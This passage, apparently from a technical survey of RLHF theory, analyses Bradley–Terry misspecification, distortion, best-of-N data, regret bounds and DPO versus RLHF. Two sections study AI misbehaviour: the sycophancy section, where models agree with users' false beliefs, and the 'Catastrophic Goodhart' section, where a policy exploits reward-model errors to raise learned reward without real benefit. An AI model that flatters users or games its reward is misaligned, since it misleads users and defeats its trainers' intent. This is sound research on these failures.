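The KL divergence is computed at the true reward and averaged over the states the person visits. The bound on the squared parameter error is linear in this divergence, so halving the bound on the parameter error itself requires a model with a quarter of the divergence.

Hong and colleagues consider the assumption natural, but they give a simple navigation problem that violates it. They ran experiments in small grid worlds and the game Lunar Lander, using simulated biases and data from real people. In these experiments, small divergences did not lead to large reward errors.

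For comparisons, the assumption fails even when people follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With a linear reward, the negative log-probability of one choice has the second-derivative matrix

σ'(w · z) · zzᵀ,

where w and z are again the weights and the feature difference. This matrix has rank one. Changing the weights in a direction perpendicular to z does not change the probability of the choice, so with two or more features no positive c works for a single comparison.

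An average over many comparisons can still have the required curvature. If Σ is the average of zzᵀ and λ is its smallest eigenvalue, the expected loss has curvature of at least λ/κ in every direction. The argument from the previous subsection then gives, with unlimited data,

squared weight error ≤ (2κ/λ) · average KL(p ‖ σ(u)).

So a bound of the same form holds for comparisons, with c replaced by λ/κ. This constant shrinks exponentially as R grows, and it is zero if the compared pairs miss some direction. For preference data, the optimistic conclusion of Hong and colleagues therefore depends on a limited range of rewards and a good choice of pairs.

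### Annotators who want different things

Even if every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, the group may not. Suppose that 70% of annotators have a reward gap of −1 between two responses, and the other 30% have a gap of +4. The average gap is 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 4 = +0.5, so the first response is better on average. But the probability that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it is

0.7 · σ(−1) + 0.3 · σ(4) = 0.188 + 0.295 = 0.483.

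The learned gap is the log-odds of 0.483, which is −0.07. The reward model ranks the second response higher.

The average gap has the opposite sign from the gap implied by the overall preference probability because the sigmoid flattens at large gaps. Raising the minority's gap from 4 to 40 would raise the average gap to 11.3, but the overall preference probability would rise only to 0.488. When an annotator is almost certain to choose a response, a single choice does not show how strongly they prefer it.

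The loss does not reveal this problem, because with only two responses, a reward gap of −0.07 reproduces the group's choices exactly and the excess cross-entropy is zero. As Fang and colleagues point out, the Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between rewards. A learned gap near zero could therefore mean that annotators don't care which response they get or, as in this example, that they all care but disagree about which is better.

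A third response can reveal the problem. Suppose half the annotators are indifferent among A, B and C, and the other half have rewards of 4, 2 and 0. The group's log-odds are 0.80 for A over B and 0.80 for B over C. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over C should be the sum, 1.60, but the true value is 1.05. No single reward function fits all three comparisons, even though no two annotators have opposite preferences.

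### How much average utility can RLHF lose?

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, turn this problem into a measure of a training method's quality. Each user has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to a personal Bradley–Terry model. A utility difference of 1 corresponds to a reward gap of G, so G is the largest gap any user can have. (The paper writes β for this number, which here is the price of the KL penalty.)

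A method's distortion is the highest average utility any allowed policy could achieve divided by the average utility of the policy the method produces, for the population of users where this ratio is largest. The definition assumes unlimited comparisons, so distortion measures the loss from what users' choices fail to reveal rather than from sampling error.

The example with 70% and 30% of annotators fits this definition with G = 5. If the majority's utilities are 0 for the first response and 0.2 for the second, and the minority's are 0.8 and 0, the average utilities are 0.24 for the first response and 0.14 for the second. RLHF without a KL constraint picks the second response, so the ratio for this population is 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7.

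Some loss is unavoidable. If each user provides one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that every method has a distortion of at least

(G/2) · (1 + exp(−G))/(1 − exp(−G)).

At G = 5 this is about 2.5, so for any method, some population of users gets only about 40% of the average utility it could have had. No loss function can fix this, because different populations can produce identical choice data even when the response with the highest average utility differs between them.

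RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, it picks the response with the highest overall win rate, as the Borda voting method does. This holds when both responses in a comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, because the projection then matches win rates. The distortion of this rule is at least about G and at most of order G². Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other allowed policy would beat in a direct vote, and its distortion is about G/2, the best possible.

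The gap between the two methods becomes much larger once the policy must stay near a reference policy. Nash learning still has a distortion of about G/2, but Gölz and colleagues construct cases in which RLHF's distortion grows exponentially with G. RLHF's distortion can even be unbounded for a fixed G if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, ICLR 2026) attributes the exponential bound to a mismatch between the responses in the preference data and those the reference policy produces. The projection matches win rates against the responses in the data, and a response can do well against those but badly against the reference policy's own responses. Oko and colleagues study RLHF with clipped rewards and use B for an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two distributions. In what they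 call a representative regime of the KL penalty, the distortion is proportional to G · B, up to logarithmic factors. If the compared responses come from the reference policy itself, the distortion is of order G, which is optimal up to a constant.

For a pipeline like InstructGPT's, where most of the compared responses came from fine-tuned models similar to the reference policy, this guarantee is much better than the exponential bound. It still allows a considerable loss, because a distortion of order G means that the share of achievable utility can fall in proportion to 1/G. Both results describe the worst-case population, so they don't estimate the loss for the people who actually use a language model.

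### Data built by best-of-N sampling

In many preference data sets, the randomness comes from sampling rather than from human judgement. Best-of-N data, which pair the best of N samples with a rejected response, are one example. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) examines what reward a model learns from such data if the judge always picks the response with the highest latent reward.

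The answer rests on a theorem by Pukdee and colleagues about how chosen and rejected responses arise. Suppose the chosen response is a draw from a distribution p₊ and the rejected one is an independent draw from p₋. The probability of seeing y chosen over y′ is then proportional to p₊(y) · p₋(y′), and the probability of the opposite is proportional to p₊(y′) · p₋(y). The log-odds are therefore a difference between two terms, one for each response, so the data follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly with reward

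r(y) = ln(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

The learned reward measures how much more often a response appears among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones, whatever the two distributions are.

In the best-of-N design from earlier, p₊ is the distribution of the best of N samples and p₋ is the base distribution. The best-of-N paper proves that the recovered reward ranks all responses in the same order as the latent reward. But the differences in recovered reward between responses depend on N and on the base distribution, as a case with four equally likely responses shows.

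| Samples, N | Worst response | Third best | Second best | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.10 | 1.61 | 1.95 |
| 8 | 0 | 5.54 | 8.75 | 10.98 |

Only the order of the latent rewards affects this table, so latent rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3 give the same learned rewards as 0, 98, 99 and 100. A reward model trained on such data can have zero excess cross-entropy and rank the responses perfectly even though the gaps between its rewards don't measure how much better one response is than another.

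In practice, the rejected response usually comes from the same N samples, either at random or as the worst of them. The chosen response then always has the higher latent reward, so the label for a given pair never varies. A reward model that ranks every pair correctly can therefore always lower its expected loss by widening the gaps between rewards, as it can lower its training loss when the training set has one label per pair. With an unrestricted class of rewards, the expected loss has no finite minimiser and training pushes the gaps towards infinity. The size of the gaps then depends on regularisation and on when training stops.

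A bounded class does have a minimiser. The best-of-N paper shows that this minimiser approaches the one for independently drawn rejected responses as N grows. The mean squared difference between the two minimisers' gaps is at most a constant divided by N − 1 when the rejected response is drawn at random from the pool, and shrinks exponentially in N when the rejected response is the worst in the pool.

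A simple calculation explains both rates. If each response is rare, an independent draw beats the best of N with probability 1/(N + 1), which is 20% for N = 4 and 6% for N = 16. Labels contradict the latent ranking only in these cases. If the rejected response is instead the worst of a separate set of N samples, the probability is 1/70 for N = 4 and falls roughly by a factor of four with each further sample. As contradictory labels disappear, the two designs produce nearly the same data.

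The convergence offers limited reassurance because the gaps of the log-ratio reward grow in proportion to N, so a class with a fixed bound cannot contain that reward when N is large. The theorem can then compare only the best-fitting bounded rewards for the two designs, both of which depend partly on the bound.

A larger N also reduces connectivity, because nearly every comparison involves one of the few best responses. In the paper's synthetic experiments, larger values of N gave higher accuracy when comparisons were scarce, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to 10 percentage points. On prompts from UltraFeedback, 2,048 comparisons with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. Smaller values of N never overtook larger ones on these prompts.

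Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley–Terry model may be misspecified when the two responses in a pair are not independent, as when someone edits a rejected response to produce the chosen one. They suggest testing for independence, but acknowledge that this may be difficult for data as complex as text.

### When average log-odds and learned rewards disagree

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study when a reward model favours responses that agree with a false belief over responses that correct it. They measure annotators' bias as the average log-odds that an annotator prefers an agreeing response to a correcting one. If annotators choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, this average equals the learned reward gap between the two groups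 of responses. A reward model can therefore favour agreement because annotators do, even without any statistical error.

If the Bradley–Terry model is wrong, the two numbers can have opposite signs. The paper's counterexample has two agreeing responses, a and b, and two correcting ones, c and d. The base policy produces a, b, c and d with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which also determine how often each pair occurs. The table gives the preferences between the groups.

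| Pair | Real probability that the agreeing response wins | Log-odds | Probability predicted by the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against c | 0.414 | −0.35 | 0.40 |
| a against d | 0.126 | −1.94 | 0.50 |
| b against c | 0.356 | −0.59 | 0.47 |
| b against d | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.58 |

The average log-odds are +0.316, which suggests a bias towards agreement. Yet the learned reward averages 0.066 lower for the agreeing responses.

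The positive average comes entirely from b against d, where people are so nearly unanimous that this one pair outweighs the other three in log-odds. The projection matches win rates instead. Adding its conditions for a and b shows that the predicted share of mixed comparisons won by agreeing responses must equal the real share, 48.4%. The learned gap is slightly negative for much the same reason as with the 70% and 30% of annotators, because a very strong preference adds little more to a win rate than a fairly strong one.

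The preferences in this example are odd. People prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b, which is a cycle, and the first two preferences are stronger than 90%. The counterexample proves that the sign can flip, but not that it often does.

Shapira and colleagues also prove when it cannot. Suppose that the real and predicted probabilities on mixed pairs all lie between δ and 1 − δ, and let ε be the mean absolute difference between them. Then

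learned gap ≥ average log-odds − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

This bound is of the same kind as the one with two sources of error. A probability of 1 − δ corresponds to a gap of R = ln((1 − δ)/δ), and δ(1 − δ) is exactly σ'(R). In the counterexample, δ is 0.02 and ε is about 0.17, so the correction is 8.8 and the bound does not guarantee the sign. The bound would be much more useful with milder preferences. If all probabilities were between 0.1 and 0.9 and ε were 0.02, the correction would be 0.22.

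Shapira and colleagues also measured the reward gap directly, using public reward models and prompts in which the user suggests a wrong answer or objects to a correct one. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing responses had a higher average reward than correcting ones. The two sets of responses were generated with different system instructions, so some of this gap may reflect their style, as they point out. The measurement also can't distinguish annotators' bias from a failure of the Bradley–Terry model.

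### Less noise around the same projection

A developer who suspects misspecification could switch to a richer model of preferences, but may still want a single reward to optimise. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) proposes variance-reduced preference optimisation (VRPO) for this case. It keeps the simple reward model and uses a second, more flexible model to reduce the noise in its estimates.

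The method relies on the fact that the projection depends on which pairs people compare. If some reward function fits every pair, an unusual sample of pairs does not bias the estimate. If none does, different pairs shift the estimate towards different reward functions, so selecting pairs at random adds to the noise already in the labels.

VRPO first trains the flexible model to predict choice probabilities. This model need not assign rewards at all, so it can represent cycles. VRPO then trains the reward model on a loss with three parts:

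The combined loss is the loss on the real labels, minus the loss on the same pairs with the flexible model's predicted probabilities as labels, plus the loss on freshly generated pairs with those predicted probabilities as labels.

The fresh pairs come from the reference policy, which is assumed to have produced the original responses too. If it did, the last two parts have the same expected value and cancel on average. The target is still the original projection, but the fresh pairs remove much of the noise that comes from which pairs happen to be in the data set.

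Ye and colleagues prove that, for large n, the parameter estimates vary less around the projection than those from ordinary training, provided the flexible model's predictions approach people's real choice probabilities. The variance falls by an amount of order 1/n. If the reward model is correctly specified, there is no gain to first order, because the choice of pairs then adds no such variance.

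The expected regret of the resulting policy similarly splits into the regret of the policy trained on the projection itself and a term that reflects the variance of the estimates. VRPO reduces only the second term, so even with unlimited data, a policy trained with it still reflects any errors in the projection. On Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data set, evaluators preferred VRPO's responses to those of the baselines 77–81% of the time. These win rates show better policies on that data set, but they don't measure how far the projection is from a reward people would endorse.

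## Does a small preference error lead to a good policy?

A policy's regret is the true objective value of the best policy minus that of the policy obtained. A small preference error guarantees low regret only if the policy keeps to responses like those in the data. Two derivations, one without a KL penalty and one with it, show where this condition is needed. Both assume that people follow the Bradley–Terry model, that all true and learned reward gaps are at most R in size, and that the two responses in each comparison are drawn independently from the same distribution, μ.

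### Regret without a penalty

Let π* be the policy with the highest average true reward and π̂ the policy with the highest average learned reward. Let s(y) again be the reward error of response y. Because π̂ earns at least as much learned reward as π*, we can add its lead in learned reward to the regret without making the total smaller. This gives

regret ≤ (average of s under π̂) − (average of s under π*).

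The right side is the average gap error on pairs with one response from π̂ and the other from π*. An average never exceeds the root mean square, so the regret is at most the root-mean-square gap error on those pairs. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses the same argument for the penalised objective, where the KL terms cancel.

However, people compared pairs from μ, not from π̂ and π*. Suppose neither policy produces any response more than C times as often as μ does. Song and colleagues apply this limit to each response in the pair, which puts a factor of C² under the square root, so the regret is at most C times the root-mean-square gap error in the data.

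We can do better by treating the two policies together. Let w₁ and w₂ be the ratios of π̂ and π* to μ. The difference between the two averages of s equals the average of (w₁ − w₂)(s − s̄) under μ, where s̄ is the average of s under μ. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √(mean of (w₁ − w₂)²) · √Var(s). The mean of w₁² under μ is the mean of w₁ under π̂, which is at most C, and the same holds for w₂. The first factor is therefore at most √(2C). Since Var(s) is half the mean squared gap error,

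regret ≤ √(C · mean of e²) ≤ √(2κCε),

where ε is the average KL divergence between true and predicted choices.

With R = 2 and ε = 0.01 nats, the bound is 0.44 · √C. No policy can lose more than the largest true gap, which is 2, so the bound is informative only if C is below 21. Without a penalty, this condition is hard to meet because π̂ always gives the response with the highest learned reward, which makes C at least 1 divided by that response's probability under μ. For a 30-token summary with an average log-probability of −1 per token, this minimum is about 10¹³.

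### Regret with a penalty

Now let π* be the best policy for the true reward r* under a penalty of strength β. The exact solution from the introduction can be rearranged as r*(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we substitute this into the objective, its value for any policy π becomes β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The last term is zero for π* itself, so

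regret = β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, use this identity to compare RLHF with DPO.

The policy trained on the learned reward is proportional to π* · exp(s/β). We can move from π* to π̂ through the policies π_t, which are proportional to π* · exp(ts/β) for t from 0 to 1. Let B(t) be the logarithm of the average of exp(ts/β) under π*. Its first derivative is the average of s/β under π_t, and its second derivative is the variance of s/β under π_t. Writing out the divergence gives

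KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = B′(1) − B(1).

Since B(0) = 0, this is the height of B at 0 above its tangent at 1. By Taylor's theorem, it equals half the second derivative at some t in between, and so

regret = Var(s under π_t)/(2β).

This is an equality, with a separate t for each prompt.

Coverage turns it into a bound. The variance under π_t is at most the mean squared distance of s from any constant, including s̄. If no policy π_t produces a response more than C times as often as μ, that mean is at most C · Var(s under μ), which is at most Cε/σ'(R). Therefore

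regret ≤ Cε/(2βσ'(R)).

Halving the preference divergence now halves the bound, whereas the unpenalised bound falls only by a factor of √2.

In the earlier example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the reward model overrates the best one by one unit. With β = 1 and a uniform reference policy, π* gives the best response with probability 0.67 and π̂ with probability 0.84. The KL divergence from π̂ to π* is 0.082 nats, so the regret is also 0.082. With β = 0.1, both policies give the best response almost every time, and the regret is about 0.000005. A smaller penalty is harmless here because the error doesn't change which response ranks first.

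The bound cannot depend on that information, so it must hold in the worst case. If the data come from the reference policy, the ratio of any π_t to π_ref is at most exp(R/β). The table uses R = 2 and ε = 0.01. Its last column gives the largest regret that the reward range allows without any data.

| β | Largest C | Penalised bound | Square-root bound | Limit from the range alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
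| 2 | 2.7 | 0.065 | 0.72 | 1 |
| 1 | 7.4 | 0.35 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 22,000 | 5,200 | 65 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 485 million | 230 million | 9,600 | 4 |

At β = 1, the data imply that regret is at most 0.35. At β = 0.1, which Agarwal and colleagues used for DPO in their summarisation experiment, both bounds are vacuous. C reaches exp(R/β) only if the reference policy almost never produces the response with the highest reward. If it produces each response that matters with probability at least 0.1, C is at most 10, and the square-root bound is 1.4 for any β.

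Low regret is also a weaker guarantee of good responses under the penalised objective. This objective penalises distance from the reference policy, so when β is very large, even the reference policy has almost no regret, however poor its responses are.

### When more comparisons do not help

Zhu and colleagues prove that coverage can fail however large the sample is. They construct a problem with four responses and a linear reward. On this problem, the greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest learned reward, has an expected regret of at least 0.1 for every sample size above 1.

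This can happen with only three responses. Suppose a good response has a true reward of 1, while a common and a rare response both have 0. People compare the good response with the common one n − 1 times and with the rare one only once. The rare response wins that comparison half the time. When it does, maximum likelihood puts its reward above the good response's by as much as the model allows, say 2, and the greedy policy picks it. The expected regret therefore stays at about 0.5 however large n is. Yet even when the rare response wins, the average preference divergence is only about 0.43/n, because the badly predicted pair accounts for only one of the n comparisons. C grows as fast as the error shrinks, so their product never approaches zero.

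Pessimism fixes this by judging each policy on its lowest plausible value given the data. Zhu and colleagues take all reward weights close enough to the maximum-likelihood estimate to be consistent with the labels, and choose the policy whose lowest value over this set is highest. Because the rare response appears in only one comparison, its reward is almost undetermined and could plausibly be low, so the pessimistic policy picks the good response.

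If the set contains the true weights, the chosen policy's true value is at least its pessimistic value, which is at least the pessimistic value of π*. The regret is then at most the amount by which pessimism undervalues π*, so it is enough for the data to cover π*. In the four-response problem, the regret falls as 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on n, the number of features and the coverage of π*, so no method can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor.

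The set of plausible rewards is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty in RLHF plays a similar role. It does so only partly, because it penalizes the average logarithm of π/π_ref, while the reward error depends on the ratio itself. Suppose the reference policy gives a response one time in a million, and a new policy gives it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves as before. The KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, although the ratio for that response is 10,000.

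The χ² divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref under π, minus 1, is 100 for the same change. It leads to a pessimistic bound in a few lines. Let V be the variance of s under π_ref. By Cauchy–Schwarz, moving from π_ref to π changes the average reward error by at most √(χ²(π) · V), and this is at most (λ/2) · χ²(π) + V/(2λ) for any λ > 0. If a developer maximises the learned reward minus (λ/2) · χ²(π), the reward lost relative to any comparison policy π° is at most

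λ · χ²(π°) + V/λ.

With the best λ, this becomes 2√(χ²(π°) · V), where V is at most κε. Only the comparison policy has to be close to the data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (ICLR 2025) uses this idea in an offline method that adds a χ² term to the penalty behind DPO. Its guarantee also needs coverage of only the comparison policy.

Later work has found conditions under which developers don't need pessimism. Wu and colleagues (2025) derive their guarantee for greedy optimisation from the fact that bounded rewards and a fixed β limit π/π_ref. Kim and colleagues (2026) collect new comparisons from the current policy, so coverage improves each round.

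### Heavy-tailed errors

The KL penalty can fail completely if reward errors are unbounded. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies a learned reward equal to the true utility plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than exp(−tx) for every t > 0. If the learned reward of the reference policy's responses is heavy-tailed, then for any target M and any δ > 0, however small, some policy has an average learned reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below δ.

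The construction raises the total probability of all responses with reward above x to c/x, for a constant c, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the reference policy is roughly (c/x) times the logarithm of one over those responses' original total probability. In a heavy-tailed distribution, that logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the divergence goes to zero as x grows, while the gain in reward does not. If the true utility is light-tailed, its average stays near the reference policy's level, because a policy so close to the reference can't change it much. The average learned reward can therefore become arbitrarily large without any improvement in utility.

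This doesn't contradict the bounds above, which assume that reward gaps are at most R. The reward error then has a range of at most 2R, so by Pinsker's inequality, moving from π_ref to π changes the average error by at most R · √(2 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)). With R = 2 and a KL divergence of 0.01 nats, this limit is about 0.28, and it approaches zero as the divergence does. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward function prevents the catastrophe.

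But a large finite reward range R can be almost as harmful. Suppose all responses have the same true reward, but the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 100. If the compared pairs come from the reference policy, this error adds only about 0.0001 nats to the average preference divergence. Yet the trained policy gives that response almost every time with β = 1, and more than half the time even with β = 7. Capping the reward gap at 2 would reduce the response's probability to about seven in a million at β = 1. The theorem therefore doesn't apply when R is finite, but a large R can still make the factors exp(R) and exp(R/β) dangerously large.

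Capping has a drawback if the true reward has a wide range. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to consider huge gains or losses if its reward were clipped.

They also tested the tails of two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed, but its results on 30,000 sequences of random tokens were ambiguous. A search for token sequences with very high rewards found none that a policy could exploit while staying close to the reference policy. Producing the best one 1% of the time would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. These tests favour light tails, but random samples and one search method can easily miss rare extreme responses.

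Light tails alone don't guarantee a good policy either. Kwa and colleagues prove that utility grows without limit as β falls to zero if the error and the utility are light-tailed and independent, and the utility is unbounded. They expect independence to fail in practice, and say this is probably why earlier experiments found that true reward fell under strong optimisation.

### Coverage for RLHF and for DPO

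Song and colleagues define two coverage conditions for data drawn from π_ref. Global coverage limits the ratio π/π_ref for every policy π. Local coverage limits it only for policies within a given KL divergence of π_ref.

Local coverage is enough for RLHF when learned rewards are bounded. The trained policy scores at least as well as the reference policy on the penalised objective, so β times its KL divergence from the reference is at most its gain in learned reward, which is at most R. The divergence is therefore at most R/β, and only policies within that distance need coverage. Given this coverage, Song and colleagues prove that the regret is at most of order C times the root-mean-square reward error.

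The ratio may still be huge inside this region, as the one-in-a-million response shows. Song and colleagues recognise the problem and assume that C is reasonably small. They also conjecture that RLHF needs more than coverage of π*, because the KL penalty isn't pessimistic enough.

DPO needs the stronger, global condition. Suppose the reference policy gives each of two equally good responses half the time and never gives a third. A policy that gives the first two with probability 0.05 each and the third with probability 0.9 still implies the correct reward gap, zero, between the first two, which are the only pair in the data. Its preference divergence is therefore zero, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is infinite, so its objective value is minus infinity. RLHF avoids this because it multiplies each reference probability by a finite factor, so a response with probability zero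 stays at zero.

Song and colleagues prove that the failure can still occur when DPO's implied rewards themselves, not just the differences between them, must be nearly right. With β = 1, an implied reward that is 0.1 too low on both responses still leaves about 10% of the probability for the third. Real language models give every response some probability, so the loss would be large but finite.

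The difference arises because RLHF applies its penalty to responses sampled from the current policy, while DPO applies its penalty only to responses in the data. Song and colleagues therefore propose HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples to DPO's loss and needs no new labels. On the TL;DR summarisation task, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 42.2% with DPO to 46.4% with HyPO for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 44.4% to 50.5% for one with 2.8 billion. The KL divergence from the reference policy fell from 44.9 to 27.1 nats for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger. HyPO's win rate was still lower than PPO's in earlier work on the task, so a better penalty may not account for all of RLHF's advantage.

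### When the reward or policy class is too small

Apart from coverage, RLHF and DPO also differ when the reward class or the policy class lacks the right function. Shi and colleagues study this case assuming unlimited data and computation. If both classes are large enough, both methods find π*. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF finds the best available policy, but DPO may not. If only the reward class is too small, DPO still finds π*, but RLHF may not.

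Suppose two good responses each have a true reward of 6 and a bad one has 0, the reference policy is uniform, and β = 1. Suppose also that every policy in the class must give the second good response the same probability as the bad one. RLHF learns the exact reward and then minimises KL(π ‖ π*) over the class. The resulting policy gives the bad response 4.5% of the time, with a regret of 0.60. DPO instead fits the policy to the choice probabilities. The implied reward of the first response is then 1.09 higher than that of the other two, and the policy gives the bad response 20% of the time, with a regret of 0.95.

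RLHF effectively uses the average of the two true gaps, 0 and 6, which is 3. DPO averages the corresponding win probabilities, 50% and 99.8%, which gives a smaller gap, as in the earlier case of annotators who disagree.

If we put the same restriction on the reward class and leave the policy class free, the results reverse. The reward model learns the gap of 1.09, RLHF turns it into the policy with a regret of 0.95, and DPO has no regret. The number of parameters doesn't settle which class is too small. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its largest policy, which had 175 billion parameters, but the optimal policy can be more complicated than the reward, as Nika and others (2024), cited by Shi and colleagues, point out.

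When the reward class and the policy class are both too small, either RLHF or DPO can produce the better policy. If the two classes match exactly, so that every available reward corresponds to an available policy, RLHF and DPO produce the same policy. In some of these problems, DPO with fresh comparisons produces a better policy than either, because its errors are weighted by how often the current policy produces each response.

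Shi and colleagues also find a difference when both classes are large enough but data are limited. In their example, only k of d features affect the reward. With n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order √(k ln d/n). The reward model's bound is smaller only when n is below about d²/(k ln d). If 10 of 4,096 features matter, that is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. The result shows an advantage for RLHF with data sets of ordinary size but doesn't establish one for much larger data sets.

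### Accurate rewards that train slowly

All these results concern the policy that exactly maximises the objective, but real training stops long before that. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that the speed of training depends on the reward variance, the variance of the learned reward over the current policy's responses to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least of order

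(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

The theorem covers any policy that generates text token by token through a softmax, and assumes training by exact gradients in very small steps. It applies to both the learned and the true reward. If the policy's likely responses all have nearly the same reward, changing their probabilities hardly changes the average reward, so the gradient is close to zero. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives are small too, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

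Accurate ranking does not guarantee a good policy, because ranking accuracy ignores the size of the gaps between rewards. For policies with a free parameter for each response, Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can take arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, while one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can raise it quickly by giving one good response a much higher reward than the rest.

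Accurate reward gaps between responses give some protection against slow training. The standard deviation of the learned reward is at least that of the true reward minus that of the reward error. If the gap errors are small on the policy's own responses, the learned reward varies nearly as much as the true one, so training is slow only if the true reward varies little.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used the reward model ArmoRM as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback responses and responses from the initial policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. A sixth ranked all responses as ArmoRM did but with smaller differences between their rewards. After normalisation, the reward variance was 0.63 for the model trained only on the policy's own responses, 0.31 for the one trained only on UltraFeedback, and 0.11 for the sixth.

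The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the six models, the increase in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. It correlated most strongly, at 0.94, with the average of variance and accuracy. In the first couple of epochs, some learned rewards worked better than ArmoRM itself, whose variance was 0.26. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned rewards and could then fall.

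The correlation comes from only six models, one of them built to be slow. The theorem also can't account for the size of the effect, because cutting the variance from 0.63 to 0.11 raises its lower bound on training time by a factor of only 1.8. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest gain in learned reward for every initial policy, but its poor accuracy kept this gain from leading to a higher true reward.

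### How much reward can the comparisons buy?

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how far a policy should move from the reference for a given amount of preference data. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses admissible. A policy may use M comparisons and may be at most K nats from a reference policy that knows nothing about the rewards. Measured in standard deviations of the reward, its average gain is at most

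√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The limit from K follows from how unlikely high rewards are under the reference policy. If rewards are normally distributed, a policy K nats away from the reference can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations. The limit from M follows from the number of responses compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, about 2pM of them admissible, and the data contain no information about other responses. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most about √(2 ln(2pM)) standard deviations above average. Aouad and colleagues also construct a data set and a policy that achieve this rate up to a constant factor.

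More data therefore raises the ceiling very slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The KL budget should grow like ln(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and increasing it further only adds the risk that the policy exploits reward-model errors.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to label pairs of responses, then trained smaller models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. For each of ten data sizes, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, they measured the highest true reward that any amount of optimisation reached on new prompts. The optimisation method was either best-of-N selection, which picks the best of up to 8,192 samples, or exponential reweighting of the samples. The table shows how much of the variation each formula explains (R²) under best-of-N selection with the smallest model.

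| Labels | √(ln M) | ln M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| Bradley–Terry noise | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |

The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(ln M) from ln M much less well, because each is nearly a linear function of the other over this range. With noise-free labels, √(ln M) fits significantly better than ln M for the two larger models but not for the smallest. With noisy labels, the R² for √(ln M) is between 0.947 and 0.963, below the 97–99% reported in the paper's abstract.

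The theory also explains less of this fit than it seems to. In the model, a policy gains only by choosing responses that were compared, because a response that nobody compared has no known advantage. In the experiments, all the test prompts were new and none of the test responses had appeared in the comparisons, so the whole gain came from generalisation. The fraction p represents generalisation, but nobody measured it.

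For noisy labels, the proof that the rate is achievable gives a useful guarantee only for datasets too large to collect. It puts an upper bound on the reward lost by ranking responses by their win rates. This bound contains the exponential of a constant times √(ln M), because the sigmoid flattens when two responses have very different rewards. If the standard deviation of the reward is one Bradley–Terry unit, the bound falls below 0.1 only at about 10⁷⁸ comparisons.
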